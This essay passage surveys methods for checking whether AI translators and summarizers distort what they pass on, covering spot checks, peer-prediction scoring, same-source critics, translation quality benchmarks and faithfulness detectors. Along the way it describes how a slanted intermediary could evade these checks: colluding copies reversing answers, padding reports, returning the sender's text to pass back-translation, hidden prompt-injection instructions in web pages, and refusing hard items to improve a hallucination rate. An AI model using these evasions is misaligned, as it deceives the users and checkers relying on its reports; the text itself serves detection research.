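A single distortion is weak evidence of motive, but many together can reveal a slant. Suppose a checker finds 40 errors in reports to tenants, and 28 of them favour the landlord. If errors were independent and equally likely to favour either side, the chance of 28 or more favouring the landlord would be 0.0083. A checker who would have been just as suspicious of 28 errors in the tenants' favour should double that to 0.017, which is still fairly strong evidence of a slant.

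Both conditions can easily fail. If the 40 errors are ten mistakes that each occur four times, perhaps because the AI always misreads the same clause of a standard lease, then the checker has only ten independent observations. Seven or more of the ten would favour the landlord by chance 17% of the time. Innocent errors may also not split evenly. An AI that omits conditions for brevity will hurt tenants more than landlords if most conditions in landlords' messages are concessions, like the cheaper two-year lease. If 60% of innocent errors favour the landlord, the chance that 28 or more of the 40 do so rises to about 13%. A checker can estimate the split of innocent errors by giving the same messages to an intermediary that has no stake in the outcome and counting how many of its errors favour each side.

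Finding 40 errors at an error rate of 2% also requires checking about 2,000 messages, far more than one tenant will ever receive. Ten thousand tenants who each had one message checked would find about 200 distortions between them, but only if somebody collected the results.

Checks may also prevent distortion. A distortion that earns its author G doesn't pay if

q × P > G,

where q is the probability that a check catches it and P is the penalty that follows. If a distorted report earns the AI's maker $5, and a checker examines one message in a hundred and recognizes 80% of distortions, then q is 0.008 and the penalty must exceed $625. A refund of a $20 fee would deter nobody. The condition also assumes that the author cannot tell which messages will face a check, and that it responds to penalties at all. The maker of an AI probably does. A slant that the model learned in training does not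 respond by itself, so the penalty works only if it persuades the maker to look for the slant and remove it.

### Rewarding agreement

Every spot check needs someone who can read the source. Peer prediction removes that need by scoring each report against other reports on the same source. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because reporters who always say "yes" agree perfectly. The usual fix is to subtract the agreement that would occur regardless of what the source contains.

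Suppose two AIs separately read a minister's 300-page consultation and answer yes or no to a series of claims about it, half of them true. Each AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their answers to the same claim agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while their answers to different claims agree half the time. The score is the first rate minus the second, or 0.32. Two AIs that always answer "yes" score zero because they always agree, whether the claims are the same or different. If one AI deliberately reverses a tenth of its answers while the other stays honest, the score drops to 0.26.

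Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use a score of this kind to protect AI summaries of web pages. In their example, someone asks what to do in Paris today. Three pages report a severe weather alert, while two others promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to feature it. Their system works as follows:

1. Draft a summary from all the pages except the one under evaluation, and split the draft into single claims.
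2. Have a language model decide whether each page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim.
3. Score the page by its agreement with the others on the same claim, minus its agreement across different claims.
4. Drop the pages that score too low, and write the final summary from the rest.

A page cannot choose the claims that determine its score, because those come from the other pages. Its reward is visibility in the summary. If a fraction π of the claims is true, the expected score for a pair of pages that take a position on every claim is

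2π(1 − π) × ηᵢ × ηⱼ,

where η is the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. In the consultation example both values of η are 0.8, which gives 0.32 again. An author can only reduce η by misreporting what he knows, so he maximizes his expected score by telling the truth, provided the other pages are informative on average. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the method made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than majority-style methods and methods that relied on a language model's own judgment.

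However, the guarantee covers dishonest sources, not a dishonest summarizer. The system has to trust the language model that splits the draft, reads the positions and writes the summary, and that model is the intermediary. One could instead use the method to score several summarizers of the same source against each other. But Jiang and colleagues assume that whether a page addresses a claim is fixed, for example by the page's length or scope, rather than chosen, so their proof doesn't cover an intermediary that chooses what to leave out.

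### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend peer prediction to free text. Their starting point is mutual information, a measure of how much one report tells a reader about another. Two honest summaries of the same article have a lot of it, and summaries of unrelated articles have almost none. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that nobody can increase mutual information by altering a report without new access to the source. If Yᵢ and Yⱼ are what two reporters learned and θ is any rule by which the first rewrites its report, then

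I(θ(Yᵢ); Yⱼ) ≤ I(Yᵢ; Yⱼ).

A reporter whose reward depends on I therefore has nothing to gain from rewriting, however the other reporter behaves.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for ordinary prose, so Robertson and Koyejo estimate a version of it based on total variation distance. They give a language model, the critic, pairs of reports. Some pairs describe the same source and some describe different sources, and the critic has to say which is which. The score is

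true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1.

If the critic recognizes 85% of same-source pairs and 90% of different-source pairs, the score is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. A critic that guesses gets zero, as does one that always answers "same", because its rates are 1 and 0. A weak critic can only underestimate the true value, at least when it judges enough pairs for chance errors to average out.

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation over Shannon's more familiar measure because a sample can certify only a limited amount of Shannon information. Without assumptions about how reports vary, 100 pairs of reports can certify at most about 19 bits, allowing a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, and each further bit requires about 40% more pairs. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the corresponding limit for 100 pairs is within a few millionths of 1.

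A drawback of a measure with a maximum is that once the critic can tell that two reports describe the same source, further faithful detail doesn't raise the score, and a small distortion may not lower it. A report that gives the landlord's $1,900 but omits the cheaper lease still obviously comes from his message.

### Results on translations, summaries and reviews

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method in ten domains: two sets of German–English translations, seven kinds of summary (of news, chats, medical papers, Reddit stories and bills in Congress), and reviews of machine-learning papers. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, followed about 30 prompts. Some asked for accurate work and some for a change of style. Others asked for laziness or deliberate distortion, such as altering numbers, misattributing quotes, leaving out anything controversial or hinting at a conspiracy.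 GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and as an ordinary LLM judge that compared the quality of two outputs, with or without the source text.

They then measured how far each method separated the good-faith prompts (accurate or stylistic) from the lazy and distorting ones. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is conventionally a large effect, and a negative value means the method scored the lazy and distorting prompts higher on average.

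| Cohen's d | Same-source critic | Judge with the source | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (2 domains) | 3.1 to 3.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Summaries (7 domains) | 5.9 to 7.2 | 2.7 to 8.1 | −0.3 to 3.3 |
| Peer review (1 domain) | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

The judge without the source is in the same position as most people who rely on an intermediary, and it ranked bad work above good in book translations, one-sentence news summaries and peer review. It gave summaries with invented hints of conspiracy an average score of 0.78 and human-written summaries 0.12. The same model did much better when it only had to decide whether two reports shared a source. But a judge that could see the source beat the critic on book translations and medical summaries.

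The effect sizes describe averages over many comparisons, and results for single items are much weaker. Robertson and Koyejo measured single-item results with the AUC, here the probability that a pair of faithful reports scores higher than a pair with only one faithful report. The critic's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 on translations and summaries, so it ranked the pairs wrongly about a quarter of the time. On peer review, the AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. ShufflEval's results were also much weaker for single articles.

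The scores for particular prompts explain some of the failures. On one set of news summaries, faithful summaries averaged 0.70, while those with altered facts averaged 0.37. Summaries that hinted at a conspiracy averaged 0.62, close to the 0.64 for human summaries, probably because adding an insinuation leaves the shared facts in place. In peer review, the critic scored reviews that misreported a paper's results at 0.89 and faithful reviews at 0.90.

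The labels are also questionable, because they depend on what the prompt asked for. Robertson and Koyejo treat a review written to gloss over a paper's limitations and a summary written in euphemisms as matters of style, so both count as good faith. Someone worried about changed emphasis would put them in the opposite category.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested the same-source critic more severely on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They compared each report with a reference, which in some datasets was another person's report on the same item. In 30 tests they tried to raise a report's score without adding information, for example by rephrasing the report, appending empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. Four LLM judges gave significantly higher scores in 18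 to 26 of the 30 tests. The critic's score never rose significantly, although it agreed less well with human ratings than the judges' scores did.

Degradation tests gave the opposite result. Xu and colleagues removed or corrupted information in 37 tests and looked for a significant fall in the critic's score. In 15 of them, the score did not fall significantly. In two of the three peer-review datasets, this happened even when the verdict was switched between favourable and unfavourable. We would expect such failures from a method that checks only whether two reports describe the same thing.

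Their own version of the critic splits the reference into single claims, checks whether the report supports each one, and subtracts the support for claims about an unrelated item. It missed only three of the 37 degradations and withstood all 30 manipulations. The degradation that the LLM judges missed most often was a report written from very little material, such as a headline and opening paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the better judges, scored these thin reports higher than the originals, by 0.28 standard deviations on news summaries and 1.18 on medical answers. The claim-by-claim critic's three misses were all on thin reports, but it did not score them higher than the originals.

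A metric can pass a manipulation test and still fail to detect an intermediary's slant. It passes if a more positive or more hedged version of a report scores no higher than the original, so it can pass by giving both versions the same score. The statement-by-statement critic also checks only whether the reference's claims appear in the report, so an invented extra symptom in a patient's translated answer would not lower the score as long as everything else was there.

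### Collusion, padding and shared errors

The data-processing inequality does not protect against reporters who coordinate. In the consultation example, suppose both AIs reverse every answer. Each now has an η of −0.8, but the product is the same as before, so the score is still 0.32. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the other reports are informative on average. Copies of one model could follow the same rule without communicating. The inequality also does not penalize a distortion that somebody could undo. An agent that raises every price by 5% destroys no information in the mathematical sense, since dividing by 1.05 restores the original. The critic could expose that agent only by looking at the actual figures, and its question gives it little reason to do so.

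Robertson and Koyejo tested something close to collusion by giving reports shared surface patterns, including strings of repeated characters and short codes derived from the context. All four patterns raised the critic's scores on Reddit summaries. The critic's AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge that had access to the source scored between 0.54 and 0.67. However, the patterns were fixed, not chosen by an adversary searching for ways to fool the critic.

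Padding a report is easier than colluding with another agent. An agent can fill its report with details that any other report on the same source is likely to mention. The tenant's agent might include the address, the landlord's name, the time of the viewing and the $1,900, and leave out the two-year lease. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test this, and their theorem does not cover it. Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of padding, empty sentences that fit every source, and the comparison with an unrelated reference cancels their effect. A strict word limit would discourage padding, since each extra detail would displace another. Scoring only the claims that affect the receiver's decision would work better, but someone would have to list those claims.

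Shared errors are the hardest weakness to remove. Both scoring methods assume that, given the truth, one reporter's mistakes are independent of another's. The two AIs described earlier are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of claims and are both wrong on 1%, so about one agreed answer in 82 is false. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90% and are both wrong on 5%, so one agreed answer in 18 is false. Yet their peer-prediction score rises from 0.32 to 0.40, so the method rewards them for making the same mistakes.

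Two intermediaries are more likely to share some kinds of error than others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented unrelated essays from the same Santali article, and comparing the two would have exposed the invention. They are more likely to share a slant that comes from training. Li and Shi trace their agents' concessions to training on human ratings, which many developers use, so a second agent from another company might give in to the landlord in the same way.

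Robertson and Koyejo's experiment cannot show how common such overlap is, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the AI reports. When they replaced the critic with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on two smaller samples, it still separated good work from bad, with a Cohen's d of 1.9 on book translations and 6.7 on medical summaries. But they did not change the model that wrote the reports. Using one model for all the AI reports may even have raised their scores. In peer review, the critic gave human reviews an average of 0.82 and deliberately low-effort AI reviews 0.89, perhaps because the AI reviews resembled one another.

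A user who wants a second report should therefore get it from a different developer's model, and give that model the original source without the first report. This is possible for a consultation or a log of the landlord's messages, but not for a conversation that nobody recorded. A human checker can then examine the points on which the two reports disagree. She should also check a random sample of the points on which they agree, since an error that both models make will not show up as a disagreement.

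## Tests of automatic checks on translation

Someone who cannot read a translation can still have a program check it. The program can translate it back into her language, score its quality, or compare answers to the same questions based on the original and on the translation. Researchers test these checks on translations that bilingual people have already judged. They run each check without giving it those judgments, then measure how well its results agree with them.

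### Back-translation

Back-translation needs nothing more than a second translator:

1. The sender writes a text x.
2. The intermediary translates it into a text f(x) that she cannot read.
3. A translator g, usually another program, turns f(x) back into her language.
4. She compares the result, g(f(x)), with x.

She can conclude from a match that g undid whatever f did, but not what f(x) means to the person who receives it. A program that moved every letter one place along the alphabet and then moved it back would return her text perfectly, even though the recipient would see gibberish.

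A word with two meanings can also hide an error from back-translation. Suppose an English-speaking doctor wants to know about a patient's medicines and types, "Are you taking any drugs?" The intermediary writes "¿Está tomando drogas?", which many Spanish speakers would take as a question about illegal drugs. The back-translation reads "Are you taking drugs?" The doctor sees almost her own words and moves on, and a patient on blood thinners answers no. "Drugs" is a correct translation of "drogas", but it hides the error because English uses the same word for medicines and illegal drugs.

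Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong. Suppose a patient wants to tell a French nurse that he has a frog in his throat. A French speaker would say "J'ai un chat dans la gorge", but translated back word for word, this becomes "I have a cat in my throat", and the patient may reject it.

When the same system translates a message and then translates it back, it can make the same mistake both times, such as confusing two words, and the second mistake can hide the first. A deceptive intermediary can simply return the sender's original text. A sender who suspects her intermediary should therefore use another developer's system to translate the message back, although even an honest and competent system would miss the doctor's error.

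### How quality estimation works

A quality estimation model reads the source and the translation together and predicts how a bilingual person would judge the translation. Developers usually train it on human annotations. In one common scheme, error span annotation (ESA), bilingual annotators mark the wrong words, label each error minor or major, and then rate the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means flawed and 66 means good. In another, multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), the score comes from a tally of the errors. WMT (2025), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, deducts 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major one, and a flat 25 for an untranslated passage, so a translation with six major errors scores worse than no translation.

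The developers then adjust a language model until its predictions come close to the annotators' scores. COMETKiwi, a widely used model from 2022, learned mainly from scores that people gave between 2017 and 2019. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, an open Google model, and learns from scores given between 2015 and 2023. Some models, such as xCOMET, also mark the words they predict to be wrong, which helps a bilingual editor more than a sender who can't read the marked words.

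Many developers now use an LLM judge instead of training a metric. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. One pass compares the translation with the source, one proofreads the translation alone, and one checks the whole document for inconsistent names or terms. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the summed severities.

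Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with under 30 billion parameters rank translation systems about as well as the best checkers do. The organizers of WMT's 2026 test seem to agree, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites their findings with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". With a small model, a hospital could check the translation of a patient's words without sending them to an outside company.

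### Results from WMT

WMT runs the main public comparison of these checkers. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report on 48 of them across 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems in each. They ask how well a checker agrees with bilingual annotators about which of two systems is better overall, and about which of two translations of the same passage is better. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement. These are averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

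| Checker | What it reads | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Source and translation | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.57 | 0.49 |

ChrF, a method from 2015, counts matching runs of letters between a translation and a human reference. On single passages, it beat every checker that works without a reference, including GEMBA-v2, which has GPT-4.1 mini score each passage ten times. GPT-4.1 was the best of all at ranking translation systems but, like ShufflEval, was much weaker on single passages.

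The most worrying result is in the last row, for Sentinel-cand, which the organizers included as a control. It scores a translation without using the source, so it cannot check whether any meaning was preserved, yet on single passages it did slightly better than COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1. It probably works because a weak translation system tends to both write badly and mistranslate, which makes clumsy wording a fair clue to wrong meaning. That clue would be worthless against an intermediary that writes well and subtly changes the meaning on purpose.

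Some of these results differ from those of recent years, which surprised Lavie and colleagues. They suspect that the new test material caused the difference. They had chosen unusually difficult source texts, made the passages longer and added languages. The low scores may therefore underestimate how well the checks work on a short, simple message in Spanish.

Results also vary a great deal by language. Lavie and colleagues tested whether checkers could find catastrophic translations in six target languages, defined as those the first annotator scored below 10 out of 100, and whether they could mark the same wrong characters as that annotator. A second annotator did both tasks, which gives a human score for comparison. All scores are F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that were right. "Best checker" is the best automatic result in each cell, including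 results from checkers given a reference translation, so no single program did this well throughout.

| From English into | Catastrophes: second human | Catastrophes: best checker | Marked errors: second human | Marked errors: best checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 26% | 12% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 33% | 17% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 38% | 29% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 60% | 23% |
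| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 57% | 9% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 78% | 21% |

In Russian, which has plenty of training data, catastrophic errors were rare, and even two bilinguals hardly agreed on them. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with far less data, translations often failed outright. People spotted these failures easily, and the automatic checkers did much worse. The pattern was similar in Maasai, an East African language, where the second annotator scored 93% on marked errors and the best checker scored 35%.

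The 84% for Egyptian Arabic is probably only 8 points above what a program would score by flagging every translation. Nineteen checkers scored exactly 76%, including one that never reads the translation. Some of the errors counted as catastrophic are also not the ones a user would fear most. Many of the Arabic translations were in the standard language instead of the Egyptian dialect, and some Serbian ones were in Latin script, which Serbian readers know well.

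### Languages with few bilinguals

One of the 2025 test sets contains human scores for translations in 11 language pairs involving languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Most checkers' rankings correlated with the human rankings at less than 0.4. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was around 0.1, so users could learn almost nothing about a translation's quality from the checker's score.

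Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, cover far more languages by doing without human scores. They ran nine quality estimation models on professional translations in 41,412 directions between 204 language varieties. Since the translations are professional, a good checker should score them close to 1. The highest average score for any model was 0.62, and COMETKiwi's was 0.33. Scores were higher where a model's documentation listed the target language as supported. The test detects only false alarms, because a checker that scored every translation 1 would rank first. False alarms still matter, because a user whose faithfully translated message gets 0.33 will either discard it or learn to ignore the score.

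WMT (2026) extended its test to 21 language pairs, including English into Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. It also added a task closer to what an ordinary user needs, in which a checker must identify passages that are free of errors and could be released without human review.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, wanted to test their checker on Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct, and damaged the rest with punctuation errors, missing words, random Sámi words and bits of the source text. They admit that this is "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". A checker that finds random words may still miss a wrong dose, and Garland and Berger, like the people who would use the checker, could not have caught that error by reading the text.

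FACET's results for Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, also look odd. GPT OSS 120B, a model that came about 18th on average, ranked first for Ladin, while a human translator came 15th. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 mini, which does the judging, can't read Ladin well enough to rank translations than that GPT OSS 120B is unusually good at it. Kim and colleagues had no human scores to check the rankings against.

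### Comparing answers to questions

A quality score doesn't tell a sender what went wrong. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, developed a method that does, for English speakers who need to decide whether a translation is safe to use:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source, and a second model removes any that the source contradicts.
2. The language model writes questions about the source, using those facts as a guide.
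3. It answers the questions from the source.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the language model answers the same questions from that text.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages their similarity.

For the patient with chest pain on the stairs, the questions might be what he feels, when it started, where it mostly happens and what his brother thinks. If the translation leaves out the stairs, three answers match and one is missing, so the score is 0.75. He can see from the mismatch which detail to repeat.

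The average is less helpful. One way to compare answers is by the words they share, which gives "since Tuesday" and "from Tuesday" a score of 0.5. A faithful translation that came back with that change and with "chest ache" for "chest pain" would also average 0.75. A user should probably read the answers and ignore the score.

Ki and colleagues developed the method on English texts about COVID-19 with correct translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to introduce eight kinds of error. The five minor kinds are misspellings, changed word order, synonyms, stronger or weaker adjectives and adverbs, and harmless expansions. The three critical kinds are expansions that add new meaning, omissions, and alterations of meaning. When Llama-3 70B generated and answered the questions, the word-overlap score averaged 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for alterations.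 Critical errors scored lower than minor ones in all five languages.

On this data, the scores also correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 in absolute value) with those of xCOMET, MetricX and a direct comparison of source and back-translation, but this shows only that the programs agree with one another. A test on BioMQM, a set of biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked naturally occurring errors, was more convincing. AskQE agreed with human ratings at least as well as the other methods did on that set. In simulated decisions to accept or reject a translation, it also led to more correct choices, though real users may respond differently.

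Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation is unlikely to hide an error and will at worst raise a false alarm. The doctor's question about drugs is a counterexample. If the model were asked what the doctor wants to know about, it would answer "drugs" from both the source and the back-translation. The method can also miss additions, because all its questions come from the source. If the translation adds that the pain spreads to the patient's arm, no question will be about his arm, and the method will catch the addition only if it changes the answer to another question.

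### Tests built from hallucinations

Some researchers have collected translations that went badly wrong, so that others can test detectors on them. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues had people label invented and missing content in 18 translation directions. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) is far larger, with 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs in which professional translators marked the hallucinated words.

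Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University, found in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that 16 of 17 language models hallucinated on 33% to 58% of a set of English texts, and the other on 84%. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary translation because the test contains only sentences that had already caused at least one model to fail. To build it, the researchers had four models translate about four million sentences into 11 languages, which produced some 16 million translations. Three AI judges voted on each translation, and five professional linguists checked those that at least two judges had flagged, which left 5,435 sentences. That is about one failure in 3,000 translations, a better guide to everyday risk for those four models, although it leaves out anything the judges missed. On older test sets, leading models almost never hallucinated.

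All 11 languages are well resourced, but failures still ranged from 51 in Chinese to 1,025 in Portuguese. The kind of failure matters as much as the number. Some 69% of GPT-4o mini's failures were translations into the wrong language, which a reader would notice immediately. But 69% of the failures by Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max were additions, which a reader has no reason to doubt. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that additions by language models are often only partly detached from the source, which makes them harder for programs to detect too.

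The ranking of the models deserves some caution because two of the top three, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also part of the panel that selected the failures. A model that judges translations may be lenient towards output like its own. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with human labels in at least 94% of cases, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out.

One of their examples comes close to self-serving mediation. The source reads, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." The Chinese translation adds that the speaker bought it on Tmall, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. They don't say which model produced this translation, and an innocent explanation is plausible, since Chinese texts about buying gadgets presumably mention Tmall often. The addition would still give Tmall free advertising that readers would attribute to the speaker.

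### Deciding which passages a person should review

Where a few bilinguals are available, a check can be useful without being right about every passage. It only has to send them to the right ones. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English, and Metzger compared five warning signs that need no human translation:

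- how rare and unformulaic the Pali is
- how far apart the source and the translation are in a numerical representation of meaning
- how much the three translations disagree
- how well the Pali survives back-translation
- how a panel of stronger language models scores the translation against the source

The panel's scores worked best by far. A person who reviewed the 10% of translations with the worst scores would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, compared with 10% for a random selection. Rare vocabulary was a reasonable guide to which passages were difficult, but not to whether they were translated well. Back-translation and disagreement between translations added only a little, though the theory of peer prediction would suggest relying on a second translation.

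The 81.6% figure depends on labels from AI judges, which assessed 3,000 items with the help of an existing human translation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from AI models making similar judgements. Metzger also labelled 500 items by hand, and the panel's scores were still the best of the five signs on those. This is reassuring, though one person's labels of religious texts are open to dispute. Even at 81.6%, nearly a fifth of the major errors would reach readers without review.

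Judges from the same class as the translators did clearly worse, even though none scored its own output. A scholar can get a stronger judge by translating with a cheap model and checking with an expensive one, but not if the translator is already the strongest model available.

### Accidents and slants

Nearly all the errors in these tests are either accidental or inserted by researchers in ways that favour no one. Robertson and Koyejo's prompts asked a model to distort on purpose, which is closer to what a self-interested intermediary might do, but they didn't ask it to favour one of two parties. A checker's performance on accidental errors may not carry over to deliberate ones.

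The scoring schemes also tend to penalise slants lightly. Ki and colleagues class a change from "small" to "very small" as a minor error, and they count it in AskQE's favour that such changes lower the score very little. That is sensible for a misspelled leaflet, but this kind of error matters a great deal when a patient's "pain" becomes "slight pain" in a report to an insurer.

One test set for WMT's 2025 round pairs a masculine and a feminine translation of sentences about people's jobs, where the source doesn't give the person's gender. The two versions should score almost the same, but all the checkers analysed significantly favoured one. In most cases it was the masculine version, though for nursing and cleaning it was often the feminine. In another test set, COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave high scores to translations that start faithfully but continue with fluent, irrelevant text.

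The closest thing to an adversary in these results is a developer who trains a translation system to score well on a particular checker. Several entrants in 2025 had done this. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have been trained this way, agreement with human judges rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET-22, a relative of COMETKiwi that uses reference translations. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with a metric used to train it. A user who receives a quality score from the company that made the translation cannot tell whether the company followed that advice.

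## Tests of automatic checks on summaries

Summaries are easier to check automatically than translations in one way, because the source and the summary are usually in the same language. But a summary, unlike a translation, has to leave out most of the source, so it is hard to say when an omission is an error, and most automatic checks don't assess omissions.

### Five ways to check the same summary

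Suppose a clinic sends two sentences to the minister's consultation: "The clinic supports the new bus route. It will object if the stop at its entrance closes." An AI summarizes them as "The clinic supports the new bus route and will pay for a shelter." The AI has made up the offer to pay for a shelter and left out the condition under which the clinic would object.

The oldest automatic method counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. In its simplest form, the ROUGE score (2004) is the share of the human summary's words that also occur in the AI's. If the human wrote "The clinic supports the new bus route if it keeps its stop", the AI's version contains seven of the 12 words and scores 58%. A faithful version, "The clinic backs the plan, provided that its stop stays", contains only five and scores 42%. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris note in *Faithfulness metric fusion*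 (2025) that such counts are still widely used because they need little computing power, although many studies have found that they match human judgement less well than other methods. BERTScore, a later method, compares numerical representations of meaning, so "backs" can match "supports".

Around 2020, researchers began to compare summaries directly with their sources. Some used entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another. The clinic's two sentences don't imply that it will pay for a shelter, so the summary fails this check. These models were trained on short texts and performed poorly on whole articles. SummaC (2022) improved their results by comparing sentences in the summary with sentences in the source. Even then, the minister would not learn from the check that the first half of the summary is right.

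Question answering gives the minister more detail. QAGS (2020) generates questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. The answer to "What does the clinic support?" is the same in both, but the source has no answer to "What will the clinic pay for?", so the summary scores one out of two. FActScore (2023), which its developers built to check biographies, splits a text into its smallest claims and checks each one. The summary again scores one out of two, and the minister can see that the claim about the shelter is unsupported.

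In a single prompt, developers can ask an LLM judge for a verdict, a score or the exact words that the source does not support. The judge does not need a human-written summary, but Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which LLM judges too often called a text faithful.

Of the five methods, only the word count registers the missing condition, and only because the human summary mentioned it.

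### A small detector and two leaderboards

The cheapest current option is a small model trained only for this task. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict on each claim and explains it. They used a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write an explanation for each claim in a labelled set. They discarded explanations that reached the wrong verdict or did not make the small model more confident of the right one. Further training rewarded the small model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

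The tests used 12 sets of labelled claims, some from summaries of news articles and meetings. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector that labels every claim faithful scores badly.

| Checker | Average score on 12 sets | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (2023) | 75.6 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 80.7 | not reported |
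| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens had the highest average score, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 test sets. Earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the examples in the original sets were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but a lead of 0.3 points still means little. The difference in cost matters much more, because at these prices someone could afford to check every sentence an intermediary writes. Splitting the claims into smaller ones before checking them changed no checker's average by more than half a point, perhaps because most of the claims were already short.

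The explanations are less well tested. GPT-4.1 rated them for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only where the verdict was correct. Users will also receive explanations of wrong verdicts, and the ratings don't measure how misleading those might be.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, also uses its own detector to rank language models on a public leaderboard by how often they put unsupported content in summaries. By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, so the company replaced the leaderboard's 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, including legal, medical and financial texts. Each model must summarize every article in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.

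At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. All of these models now have successors, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model summarizes more faithfully. A stronger model may draw more conclusions of its own, which the prompt forbids and the detector may flag even when they are correct.

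Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. To expose this, the company also publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95%.

A second Vectara leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given human-marked examples of hallucinations before it gives a verdict. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge in response to the limitations of existing detectors. The hallucination rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) run from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, on tasks that include answering questions and describing data as well as summarizing. Human-marked examples can improve a benchmark, but the minister has none for her own consultation.

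### Human labels that pass too much

The scores of all these checkers depend on human labels. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. But most benchmarks have only one label per summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators go by their overall impression. If one sentence in three is unfaithful, the summary scores 0 under the strict definition, but the average over its sentences is 0.67, which an annotator might round up to "faithful".

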